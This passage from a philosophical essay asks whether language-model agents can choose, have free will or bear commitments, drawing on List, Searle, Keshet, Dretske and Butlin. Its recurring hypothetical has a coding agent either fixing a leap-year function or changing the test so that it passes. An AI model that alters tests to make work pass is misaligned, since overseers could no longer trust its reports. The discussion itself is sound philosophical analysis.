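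Some people think that existing systems already meet the three conditions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports a 2025 study in which the philosopher Frank Martela found that two agents built on language models met all of them. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold*, the claim concerns "functional" free will, which a system has if the best way to predict and explain its behavior is to assume that it makes choices based on goals. It does not mean that the agents escape physical determinism, which people cannot do either. Critics reply in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* that functional autonomy is not the free will that responsibility requires. List agrees that responsibility requires more, including a capacity for moral thought.

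### How an option can stay open in a deterministic machine

If engineers fix the random numbers used in sampling, the coding agent's weights and the text it receives determine everything it does. It is then hard to see how the agent could have changed the test instead.

Many compatibilists say that "she could have done otherwise" means only that she would have done otherwise if she had tried. List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, finds this too weak. Someone whose obsession prevents her from even trying to leave the house might succeed if she tried, but we wouldn't say that she can leave. List instead requires that the other action itself be possible, so he has to say what "possible" means.

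The linguist Angelika Kratzer pointed out that "can" always means "can, in view of something". A Londoner can fly to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of her bank balance. List argues that when we ask what an agent can do, we mean in view of its state as an agent, not the position of every particle.

A system with four exact states, A, B, C and D, can show the difference. A is always followed by C, B is always followed by D, and C and D don't change. In a coarser description, the same system is undecided in both A and B, has corrected the function in C, and has changed the test in D.

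| What we hold fixed | What can come next |
|---|---|
| Exact state A | Corrects the function |
| Exact state B | Changes the test |
| "Undecided" | Corrects the function or changes the test |

List uses the same definition of possibility in every row. An event is possible at a given moment if it happens in at least one permitted history that matches the actual one up to that moment. If the histories must match exactly, a system that starts in A has only one history, and changing the test is impossible. If they must match only in the coarser description, two histories begin with "undecided", one for each outcome, so both outcomes are possible. The system is therefore deterministic at the exact level but open at the coarser level, even though the rule has no exceptions and the coarser state never differs unless the exact state does.

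The openness depends on how the exact states are grouped. If B also led to C, "undecided" would always be followed by a corrected function and nothing would be open. List accepts that free will as he defines it would not exist if people's psychological states turned out to determine what they do next. He thinks this is unlikely, because research on factors such as genes and upbringing has explained only part of the variation in people's behavior.

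The problem is greater for a language model that always takes the most probable token. If the description of the agent and its surroundings includes the exact text it has read, that text determines the next token and leaves no other option. List therefore needs a coarser description in terms of beliefs and goals, which is reasonable, since many wordings of a request can give an agent the same goal. But the agent might correct the function when the request ends with a full stop and change the test when it doesn't. Both options are open at the level of goals, yet the agent seems unreliable rather than free because its choice depends on punctuation.

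In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List replies to a similar worry about luck in human choices. He argues that free will requires more than having several options open. The agent must also endorse the option it takes, and its intention must make the difference. On List's view, Martin Luther could have taken back his criticism of the Church when he refused to, but only by betraying his convictions. By this standard, the agent swayed by a full stop does not control its choice.

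A perfectly reliable agent raises the opposite problem. Suppose that its goal of leaving tests alone led it to correct the function in every exact state compatible with that goal. The toy model would then contain no history in which the agent changes the test, so the agent would have no alternative to correcting the function. For people, List can point out that beliefs and preferences never fully determine what someone does, because anybody may act against their better judgement. But it would be odd if engineers could remove a machine's free will by eliminating its lapses. List could reply that an action is available whenever the best theory of the agent includes it as an option, even if the agent would never take it, but the four-state model doesn't establish possibility in that sense.

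### Is the openness only missing information?

The most common objection is that the outcome was never open. Anyone who knew that the system was in state A would know that it was going to correct the function, so "undecided" describes the observer's ignorance.

List replies that he has already granted the critic's point that the exact states determine what follows. He argues that openness is a fact about the higher-level states, even for an observer who knows everything, because "undecided" is sometimes followed by one outcome and sometimes by the other. He adds that we usually rely on the science of a subject to judge what is real in it. Unemployment doesn't appear in quantum mechanics, for example, but nobody concludes that it is an illusion. Since scientists who study human behaviour describe people as choosing between options, he thinks we should take those options as seriously as we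 take unemployment.

He also mentions a proof, worked out with Marcus Pivato, that an endless series of levels could alternate between deterministic and indeterministic. In such a world, there would be no bottom level to settle the question. The proof is less useful for computers, because a program's exact state fixes its output whatever the levels below it are like.

The reply shows that the higher-level openness is more than ignorance, but it doesn't show that this is the kind of openness a free choice needs. For that, List relies on ordinary practice. A judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise isn't asking whether he could have done so with every particle in his body in the same place. That seems right about judges, though a determined critic will say that they should ask that question.

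Other critics dispute the separation between the levels. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model from assumptions that List's view requires and concludes that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of agents. *Compatibilist libertarianism* describes an "atomic slit case" in which physical detail matters to what an agent can do. *No easy compatibilism* surveys List's proposal along with other new ones and judges them unsuccessful.

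Someone who loses this dispute can still defend the view that machines decide. In a survey that List cites, almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists, and many compatibilists don't require open alternatives at all.

### Thermostats, chess programs and better-informed observers

A test based on explanation has to exclude some systems. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett spells out how the intentional stance would explain a thermostat's behavior: it turned the heating on at noon because it noticed that the room was colder than 65 degrees, preferred 65, and believed that closing its switch would warm the room. List denies that the thermostat has free will, because a mechanical explanation is enough and is arguably simpler.

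More surprisingly, List treats a chess program the same way. The program goes through the legal moves and picks the one that scores highest on its objective function, a formula for how good a position is. This looks like choosing, but one can also describe the program as a system whose states are board positions and whose rule takes it from each position to exactly one next position. List thinks this description, which leaves out goals and options, explains the moves equally well. He concedes in a footnote that if the rule can be stated only by mentioning the objective function, the description may still rely on the language of choice.

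However, the same redescription fits the coding agent, whose states are texts and whose rule takes each text to the next. List answers that human behaviour is too complex to explain without intentions, and that an AI system's behaviour might be too. But then complexity should also count in favour of attributing intentions to a strong chess program, whose designers can't predict its moves from the code. Dung, by contrast, grants a chess program goals in a minimal sense because we sometimes understand it better by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. He grants none to a pocket calculator, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining.

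If a system's complexity is what gives it free will, then whether it has free will seems to depend on the observer. Someone who could do calculations with billions of weights in her head could predict the coding agent's every token without mentioning a goal. The agent would then seem to have free will for the programmer but not for her.

Dennett answered this worry by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order some shares and foresee each movement of his fingers. But if they use only physics, they miss that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, all with the same effect on the market. This pattern exists whether or not the Martians need it for their predictions. The observer of the coding agent is in the same position. She can calculate that it will correct the function today, but unless she groups outcomes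 by goal, she won't notice that it would also have done so if the request had been in German.

List prefers the reading on which the success of an agential explanation indicates that a system is an agent but doesn't make it one, just as a driving licence indicates that its holder can drive but doesn't give them the ability. A system could then be an agent even to an observer who has no use for the explanation. This avoids the conclusion that agency varies with the observer, but leaves it unclear what agency consists in.

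For people, List argues further that a mental state usually can't be translated into physical terms, even in principle. If a body can be in infinitely many physical states, there are more ways of grouping those states than there are finite descriptions in any language, so almost all groupings have no physical description. This argument doesn't apply to a digital program. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody could write them all out, but the number is finite, so a complete list of the texts that give the agent a certain goal exists in principle, and goals are indispensable at the level of the program only in practice.

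Bennett offers a criterion that depends less on the observer's powers. An animal looks for food in many different ways, set off by different sights and smells. These episodes are all attempts to get food, but physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that they share and other behaviour lacks. A thermostat closes its switch through the same mechanism every time, so a description of that mechanism already covers every case we might explain by saying that the thermostat wants something. On this criterion, the coding agent has a better claim to goals than the thermostat if quite different errors, files and instructions lead it to the same end through different internal processes. Researchers can investigate whether this happens, and they may find that some agents meet the criterion and others only appear to.

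### Companies

Companies are List's other example of artificial agents. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by assuming that it compares its options and chooses the most profitable, although many of its employees may care about something else. The philosopher Kendy Hess argues that a company can act on reasons that belong to the organisation itself, so she rejects the objection that companies are puppets moved by outside forces.

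In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit discuss a kind of voting problem that shows how far a group's view can depart from its members' views. Suppose a company will buy a factory only if the building is sound, the order book is full and the price is fair. Its three directors vote on each point separately.

| | Building sound? | Order book full? | Price fair? | Would buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
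| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each point gets a majority, so the company buys a factory that none of its directors would have bought. Anyone who wants to know why has to look at the company's procedure and the reasons it accepted, because no director's opinion about the purchase explains it.

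This is good evidence that a whole can have an attitude that none of its parts has. It is weaker support for the claim that a network decides, because a company's directors can decide and a network's units cannot. Someone who thinks a whole can decide only if some of its parts can could accept everything List says about companies and still deny that it applies to machines.

### Going whole hog

List argues for a possibility and says that evidence must settle whether a given system meets his conditions. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) claim that ChatGPT already understands, knows, wants and intends things, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their description of ChatGPT as "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans.

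Cappelen and Dever begin with plain observations of what the system does, such as answering a question or suggesting a restaurant. They think philosophers usually begin in the wrong place, either with the machinery ("it's just an X") or with a ready-made theory of the mind. From a few such observations, Cappelen and Dever use links between mental capacities to infer a complete set of mental states. In their view, if ChatGPT answered the question, it knew something, and if it knew something, it believed it. If it made a suggestion, it did so intentionally. They also warn against inferring from a poor performance that an ability doesn't exist, since people who make mistakes in reasoning can still reason.

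The links are plausible for people, so the argument depends on whether "it answered the question" is literally true of ChatGPT in the sense that implies knowledge. A talking clock answers the question of what time it is, but nobody thinks it has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever can reply that ChatGPT, unlike the clock, answers an enormous range of questions and can discuss its answers. But that reply relies on the range and flexibility of ChatGPT's behaviour, which makes it close to the argument from explanation that Dennett and List already use.

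*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a habit of treating them as human. If so, the argument's opening observations may already assume its conclusion. Someone who describes the output more cautiously, as text that would be an answer if a person had written it, has no reason yet to say that ChatGPT knows anything.

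## The view that deciding requires meaning and commitment

If a shop's chatbot writes "I promise to refund you by Friday", the text has the form of a promise, but it isn't clear that anyone has promised anything. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that the chatbot has made no promise, because a language model cannot commit itself to anything. The argument has five steps.

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
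2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take actions as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to take actions as their own, so they lack free will in that sense.
5. Therefore, language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

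Keshet supports the first premise by comparing a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame the deceiver because the lie, unlike the seizure, expresses a commitment to a course of action, which the deceiver can defend or take back. Nor does an output count as a decision just because it can be right or wrong, since a pocket calculator's output can be too.

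The second premise is about what a commitment involves. A woman who promises to return a book has to understand that her promise is about the book and that she is the one who has to keep it. If she forgets, she can recognise that she has failed. The third premise does not add any further power of free will. Keshet holds that people act freely when they act for reasons, regard the action as their own and control it, and that they can do all of this even if the action is determined.

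The argument does not depend on how simple a network's parts are. Keshet leaves open that intrinsic intentionality may be physical, so a brain made of mindless cells can have it. On this view, a language model lacks meaning and ownership, and more complex units would not give it either.

The conclusion is about answerable choice, but something can act in a weaker sense without being answerable. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals people have given it, with some autonomy but without human-like intentions or responsibility. The coding agent could be an agentic tool even if Keshet is right. But Keshet also denies that language models are guided by reasons, and if that is true, they don't choose for reasons either. Both denials depend on the fourth premise.

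### The thermometer and the Chinese room

Someone who sees a shape in a yard and thinks "There is a dog" is mistaken if no dog is there. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is malfunctioning, but Keshet points out that it isn't mistaken. Its reading is about the temperature only because people built it and interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The person's thought is about a dog even if no one interprets it.

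Keshet relies partly on the philosopher John Searle to show that language models resemble the thermometer. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. He uses the rules to choose which shapes to hand out in response to those that come in. He doesn't know that the incoming shapes are a story and questions about it. The story might be about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, and the question might be whether he ate it. The rules are so good that Searle's answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

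The worker in this room is a human being, far more intelligent than any unit, but his intelligence doesn't help him understand, so the thought experiment is a different argument from the one about simple parts. Searle said that machines can obviously think, because people are thinking machines, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates his narrow conclusion, that programming cannot produce real understanding, from the broader one that human minds are not computer-like systems. Only the narrow conclusion matters for Keshet.

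The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scrap paper and the symbols, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. He added that if processing inputs into outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

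The point about the stomach works against anyone who thinks that any processing is enough for understanding, but the point about memorising is weaker. Suppose the memorised program answers in Chinese that it loves hamburgers, while Searle says in English that he can't stand them. What he understands would then be a poor guide to what the program understands, if it understands anything. Searle replied that the part of him that speaks English knows what "hamburger" refers to, whereas the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. But the two sides disagree about whether that is all the Chinese part knows.

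He also considered a program that imitates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man running it by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The same could be said of a person who worked through a language model's weights on paper. The room shows that good answers don't prove understanding, but not that a system giving them has none, because the intuition that the man understands nothing is weak evidence about the whole system.

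### Can training connect words to things?

The psychologist Stevan Harnad posed the problem in a way that relies less on intuitions about the Chinese room. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, since each definition leads only to more symbols and nothing connects a symbol to a thing. He called the meaning of a computer's symbols "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Keshet applies this argument to language models because they learn words from other words.

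Harnad himself was criticizing only programs that combine symbols by explicit rules, and he did not count neural networks among them. He proposed networks as part of the solution, because a network could learn which visual features distinguish a horse from a mule or a donkey, and so connect the word "horse" to horses. His argument therefore gives no reason to doubt networks in general, though it is a fair challenge to one that has only received text. Keshet replies that models trained on both text and images still rely too much on text and describe things that aren't in the picture. That claim is about how well particular models use images, and it could be false of better models.

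Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that even a model trained only on text can have states that are about the world. They distinguish five things people call grounding and hold that the relevant one is referential grounding, the link between a representation and what it represents, rather than a link to sensory data. They imagine a model trained to predict complete recordings of people's sights, sounds and movements. It would connect words to sensations extremely well but would still only be continuing recordings of other people's dealings with the world.

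On their account, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and if learning or selection gave it the job of carrying that information. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. A language model gets its information about uranium in much the same way.

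The second condition is harder to meet. In next-token prediction, an output is wrong if the actual text continued differently, regardless of the facts about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore point to a later stage of training, when people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the model to score well with it. An answer can now score badly because it is false, so the states that produced it can misrepresent the world.

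This later stage is missing from Keshet's description of training. Keshet writes that training always gives the model the correct preceding text and that "sampling is not used during training". That describes the first stage, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own outputs and training adjusts it according to how they turn out. In the earlier example, "brake", "slow" and "swerve" had scores of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a human text happens to continue with "swerve", next-token training makes "swerve" more probable, however foolish it would be. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model draws a word and gets a reward. Suppose it draws "swerve" and the reward is −1. If training could change the scores directly, with a learning rate of 1, each score would change by

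reward × (1 if the model drew that word, otherwise 0, minus the word's probability).

The score of "swerve" changes by −1 × (1 − 0.09), from 0 to −0.91. The scores of "brake" and "slow" rise to 2.67 and 1.24. After the softmax, the probability of "swerve" falls from 0.09 to 0.02. Had the model drawn "brake" and received a reward of 1, the probability of "brake" would have risen from 0.67 to 0.77, exactly as if "brake" had been the next word in a training text. Both kinds of training use the same arithmetic, but reinforcement learning uses the result of the model's own output in place of the human text.

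Keshet's account of training therefore does not fit many of the chatbots and reasoning models that the paper is meant to cover. But correcting it doesn't prove Coelho Mollo and Millière right. The second network predicts what people will approve of, so a model can score well with a false answer that the raters believe. Training holds a model to the truth more reliably where a program checks the result, as when a coding agent's tests pass or fail.

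Another question is who sets the standard of success. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* asks "'success' to whom?" of a robot that learns words through successful communication, because its programmers had set the aim from outside. Readers raised similar doubts in comments on a 2026 blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière about their paper. One wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that a more complex chain of causes changes nothing in principle. Another pointed out that people also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts that referential grounding is the kind that matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

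Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer part of this, because they claim only that some of a model's states have content. In their view, having such states does not give the model a mind, understanding or consciousness. A simple controller's states might then have a little content too, which would be odd but not absurd.

### Meaningful for whom?

Keshet's definition of intrinsic intentionality has two requirements. A state must be about something independently of outside interpreters, and it must have meaning for the subject that is in it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account concerns the first requirement. The difference between a malfunction and a mistake depends on the second, and it is not obvious what the second requires.

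Meaning may require consciousness. Keshet says that a thermometer doesn't experience or understand temperature and that there is no evidence of a first-person perspective in language models. In a later encyclopedia entry, also called *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (2003) notes that Searle's argument also relies on consciousness. Searle knows that the Chinese symbols mean nothing to him in the same way he knows that English words do mean something. Without that appeal to consciousness, one could say that the symbols had meaning in his head and he was unaware of it. Harnad concludes that being able to pick out what words refer to may be necessary for meaning but not sufficient. Even a robot that lived among people for a lifetime without anyone noticing it was a robot might feel nothing and mean nothing, and he thinks we could never find out.

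On this reading, the fourth premise is that language models are not conscious. That may well be true, but Keshet supports it by describing next-token training, the softmax and sampling, and inferring it from that description alone would repeat the Redescription Fallacy.

On a less demanding reading, a state could be meaningful for a system if the system uses it to guide what it does and can find out that the state was wrong. The thermometer fails this test because nothing in it compares the reading with the room. The coding agent comes closer. It may treat one function as the source of the leap-year error, change it, run the test, see the test fail and look elsewhere. Calling its first diagnosis a mistake seems natural, and the agent found that mistake, although people supplied the test. On this reading, researchers would have to examine each system, and some might pass. Keshet's premise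 is therefore either a claim about consciousness that the architecture doesn't settle or a claim about function that may be false of some models.

### Whether sampling matters

The paper's title refers to a separate argument, about sampling. With sampling, the same prompt can produce different replies, which can look like choosing among alternatives. Keshet answers that randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship. This is right, so variation between replies is not evidence of free will. If a random event in a man's brain made him resign from a job he would otherwise have kept, the resignation would be less his own.

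However, Keshet would still deny, for the same reasons as before, that a language model chooses when sampling is switched off. Engineers can do this by having the model always take the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. Keshet lists it among the sampling strategies, although it involves no random draw. If randomness alone disqualified a model, the model would start to choose when an engineer turned the temperature down to zero and stop when the engineer turned it up again.

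Noise in the brain raises the same issue for people. The monkeys that watched drifting dots sometimes looked in different directions after seeing the same motion. In the drift-diffusion model, this variation comes from noise. Few people would conclude from it that the monkeys, or a person doing the same task, had not chosen.

Whether a language model's randomness enters during the comparison of tokens or after it depends partly on how one describes the process. A critic might say that it enters afterward, because the model draws its random number once the network has finished, whereas noise in the brain affects the weighing itself. But the draw can also be described as part of the comparison. If one adds to each token's score a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and picks the highest total, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. Economists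 have long used the same mathematics to model how commuters choose between the bus and the car.

It is more useful to ask how much the random draw determines. Suppose the coding agent attempts the same task 100 times and corrects the function in 98 runs, in slightly different words each time. The draw explains the wording, but something more stable explains the correction. If the agent corrected the function in 50 runs and rewrote the test in the other 50, the draw would determine which it did, and it would be hard to credit the agent with a reason for either. It is just as hard to credit a person with a reason for an opinion that changes every time someone asks for it.

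### Reasons, roles and ownership

Many compatibilists hold that an action is free if it comes from a process that responds to reasons. Replying to objections in an appendix, Keshet accepts this but says that language models fail the test because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. That conclusion does not follow from the architecture, and the training objective does not determine what the trained model responds to.

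Researchers can test whether a system responds to reasons. For example, a programmer could show the coding agent a specification proving that the test expects the wrong answer. An agent that responds to reasons should then ask to change the test, but not if the programmer only mentions an irrelevant fact, such as the day of the week. Researchers can also look for inner states that guide the agent's answers.

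Keshet treats the steps that reasoning models write before they answer as more statistical selection. This account fits one common method well, in which a model produces several answers and a program picks the most frequent one, regardless of why they agree. The account fits less well when a model finds an error in its own working and changes its conclusion as a result.

Another objection is that language models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet answers that a model may write that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and defend breaking them in another, without any capacity to reconcile the two. Keshet is right that fluent moral argument is weak evidence of commitment, since a barrister can argue either side. But people also contradict themselves, and anyone can test whether a model reconciles its statements when it sees both.

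Keshet's reply to functionalism is less successful. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role. Pain, for example, is whatever state is usually caused by injury and causes wincing, worry and efforts to make it stop. Keshet objects that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. This works against someone who looks only at behaviour, but functionalists also care about how states cause one another inside the system, which is why they can deny that Blockhead thinks. To refute them, Keshet would need to show that even the right inner organisation is not enough to make a system's states meaningful to it. The Chinese room is the best-known attempt to show this, but it faces the objection that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person inside does not.

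Keshet objects that the intentional stance, which treats a system as if it had beliefs, helps us predict the system but doesn't show that its beliefs mean anything to it. Dennett would deny that there is a further fact about whether they do. Their disagreement matters little for the conclusion about responsibility, though, because even List thinks that responsibility requires more than being usefully treated as having beliefs.

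The remaining requirement is the capacity to take actions as one's own. Keshet says that a model's computation involves no self-reference, but experiments reviewed in Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) show that this claim is too strong. In some, models partly recognised text they had written earlier. In others, models that had acquired a habit through extra training could describe it when asked. Fenoglio also reports evidence that models have a limited and very unreliable ability to notice concepts that a researcher has inserted into their activations.

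Fenoglio nevertheless agrees with Keshet that language models bear no commitments. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, he argues that a commitment is a standing within a social practice. Someone with a commitment can be challenged and sanctioned, and bears the consequences of being wrong. No test of behaviour can reveal such a standing, just as a person may know the law as well as any judge but cannot pass sentence without being appointed.

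This is a better reason than intrinsic intentionality to deny that today's models make answerable choices, because it doesn't require settling whether they are conscious. The denial is also less permanent. If models lack a place in a practice, different institutions might give them one, and Fenoglio leaves that possibility open. Companies already make binding promises, although few people think companies are conscious.

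We would first have to know what was making the promise. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in a modern agent belongs to the language model, to the program that plans its steps or to the whole arrangement with its memory and tools. The same question applies to commitments. The model behind the shop's chatbot may be talking to thousands of customers at once, and it may retain nothing from a conversation after it ends unless other software stores it. For now, the shop is the obvious party to hold to the refund.

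### When the reasons are balanced

In *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, Swanepoel and Corks (2024) defend a narrower claim about commitment. They begin with an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, in which someone choosing between becoming a philosopher and a trapeze artist weighs everything and finds the reasons equal. She could toss a coin, but that seems wrong for such an important choice. She could go through the reasons again, perhaps forever. Chang suggests a third possibility, in which she commits herself to one consideration, such as her secret love of sequins, and makes it her reason by an act of will. She then has more reason to join the circus than before, and her choice helps make her the person she becomes.

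Swanepoel and Corks argue that this ability is a hallmark of agency and that AI systems lack it. Their machine examples are groups of neural networks that vote. Suppose ten networks classify a photograph, five for "dog" and five for "cat". The system may pick "dog" because dogs were more common in the training data, compare how confident the networks were, or look for the most similar stored picture. If these methods fail, it may draw a random number or follow a fixed rule that gives the same result every time, such as taking the lowest-numbered network's answer. The system does not make anything its reason in any of these cases.

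Swanepoel and Corks's main human example is a manager choosing between two equally good job candidates. She notices that one belonged to a debating club, takes this as her reason and hires that candidate. They admit that an observer may find this arbitrary, but they think the manager is fully exercising her agency. Her choice is harder to defend than they suggest. If debating matters for the job, the candidates were not equally good. If it doesn't, the rejected candidate might fairly complain, and drawing lots would have treated them more equally.

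The argument works better for the choice of a career, where the chooser is mainly shaping her own life. But its defenders must still explain how willing a reason differs from picking an option and finding a reason for it afterwards. Part of the difference must lie in what the chooser does later. If the trapeze artist's love of sequins plays no part in anything she does after choosing, she probably didn't commit herself to it.

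The contrast with machines is less sharp for language models than for voting classifiers. A model asked to choose between the two candidates can write that it prefers the debater and give debating as its reason. That sentence then influences what it writes in the rest of the conversation, as any earlier text does. But it may not influence the next conversation, in which the model could prefer the other candidate for an equally good reason. An engineer could store the sentence and supply it next time, but the model would then be following a record of its preference, and Keshet would say that it still had not made the preference its own.

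## The view that deciding requires purposes of one's own

A preference can also fail to be a system's own because someone else put it there. The coding agent that corrects the leap-year function aims at a passing test, but only because a programmer asked for one, and it does what programmers ask because a company trained it to. Some philosophers and biologists accept that such a system pursues goals but deny that this is enough for agency, because they think agency also depends on where the goals came from.

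### Why a state leads to one movement and not another

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to show how reasons can affect what a body does if nerve impulses control it. If biology explains every movement a man makes on his way to the fridge, his wish for a beer seems to have nothing left to explain. According to *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989), Dretske answered that one can ask two different questions about the same movement.

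Suppose that a friend's garage door opens because heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. The heat is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat is connected to the garage door and not to the furnace. The structuring cause explains that connection. It may be that the owner found that an open door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in hot weather. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, defines a structuring cause as an event that makes a triggering cause produce its effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and the program are the structuring causes. When the one-unit brake stops the car, the lorry triggers the braking, and the training step that raised the weight on nearness from 2.0 to 2.26 is part of the structuring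 cause.

Dretske proposed that what a state indicates about the world can help to explain how an animal comes to be wired. For example, when a young bird first sees a certain striped beetle, its visual system enters a state, C, that goes with the stripes. At first C makes no difference to what the bird does, and it pecks at the beetle as it would at any other. The beetle tastes foul, and after a few such meals, C makes the bird turn away. A neuroscientist could describe how the stripes produce C and how C moves the bird's muscles, but would still have to explain why C now leads to turning away instead of pecking. It does so because C went with the stripes, and the striped beetles were the ones that tasted foul. If C had occurred at random, the bad meals would not have linked it to turning away.

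Dretske held that once C has gained control of the bird's movements in this way, it has the function of indicating what it indicates, and it counts as a belief or at least a primitive version of one. This doesn't depend on anyone interpreting it. It is less clear exactly what the belief is about, because one state can indicate many things at once, as C indicates both the stripes and the foul taste. If the bird later avoids a harmless fly with the same stripes, it is mistaken about the taste but not about the stripes.

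A chick that hatched with the same aversion would not be acting for a reason on this account, because nothing that had happened to it connected C to turning away. According to *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer, 2007), Dretske likewise denied that a plant whose flowers change colour in summer does so to attract pollinators, because the flowers would change colour whether or not pollinators came. The trained bird is different because it would have gone on eating the beetles if they had tasted good.

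Lockery and Stich argued that Dretske's account fits what biologists know about conditioning in animals but misses necessary features of human thought. A woman who reads that a kind of mushroom is deadly will avoid it, even if no mushroom has ever made her ill. Her new belief guides her immediately, without a series of rewards and punishments to connect it to her movements.

### Does training do the same for a network?

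In one respect it clearly does. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) uses the example of AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. After some training, a certain pattern of activations may correlate with pictures of pandas. Gradient descent tends to preserve the weights through which this pattern leads to the answer "panda", because the pattern correlates with pandas. This is the same sort of explanation as the one for the bird.

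Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its answers don't affect which picture it gets next, and each training picture comes with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system receives only a score, and its outputs change the situation it faces next. To do well, it has to learn actions that lead to higher scores later.

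Butlin's main example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games at human level from the picture on the screen and the score. It uses a method called Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will eventually follow each action. After each action, the method corrects the estimate in the direction of

reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action) − (current estimate),

where γ is a number that usually makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose a player can either take a coin, which gives 1 point and ends the round, or fetch a key, which gives nothing but opens a door worth 10 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the system stores a separate estimate for each action. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction moves an estimate by half the amount in the formula.

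The first time the system happens to fetch the key, the formula gives 0 + (0.9 × 0) − 0 = 0, so its estimate for fetching the key doesn't change. It then opens the door and gets 10 points, which ends the round, and its estimate for opening the door rises from 0 to 5. The next time it fetches the key, the formula gives 0 + (0.9 × 5) − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for fetching the key rises to 2.25. The coin can never be worth more than 1, so the system now prefers the key because of what fetching it led to, not because anyone told it that fetching the key was right.

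Butlin holds that only a system whose learning is sensitive to such consequences is an agent, so agency depends on a system's history. A network trained to copy DQN's moves from labelled examples would not be an agent, even if it played identically, but DQN would still be one after engineers froze its weights. Butlin accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, produced by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent either. That is hard to believe, because the replica would jump out of the way of a bus just as the original would, and apparently for the same reason.

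Like AlexNet, a language model trained only to predict text produces outputs during training that don't affect its later inputs. Butlin says such a system could produce one output for the sake of later ones only if its training let outputs affect inputs and evaluated whole sequences. Developers can meet both requirements by letting a coding agent work through a long task and rewarding it if the tests pass at the end. What the agent reads depends on which files it opened, and the reward depends on everything it did. By Butlin's standard, an agent trained this way can have goals.

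A system can have a goal in this sense without having it in mind. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. A system that fetches a key only because it has learned a high estimate of that action's value would be acting from habit, whereas one that has worked out that the key opens the door could be acting for a reason.

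### Who does the selecting

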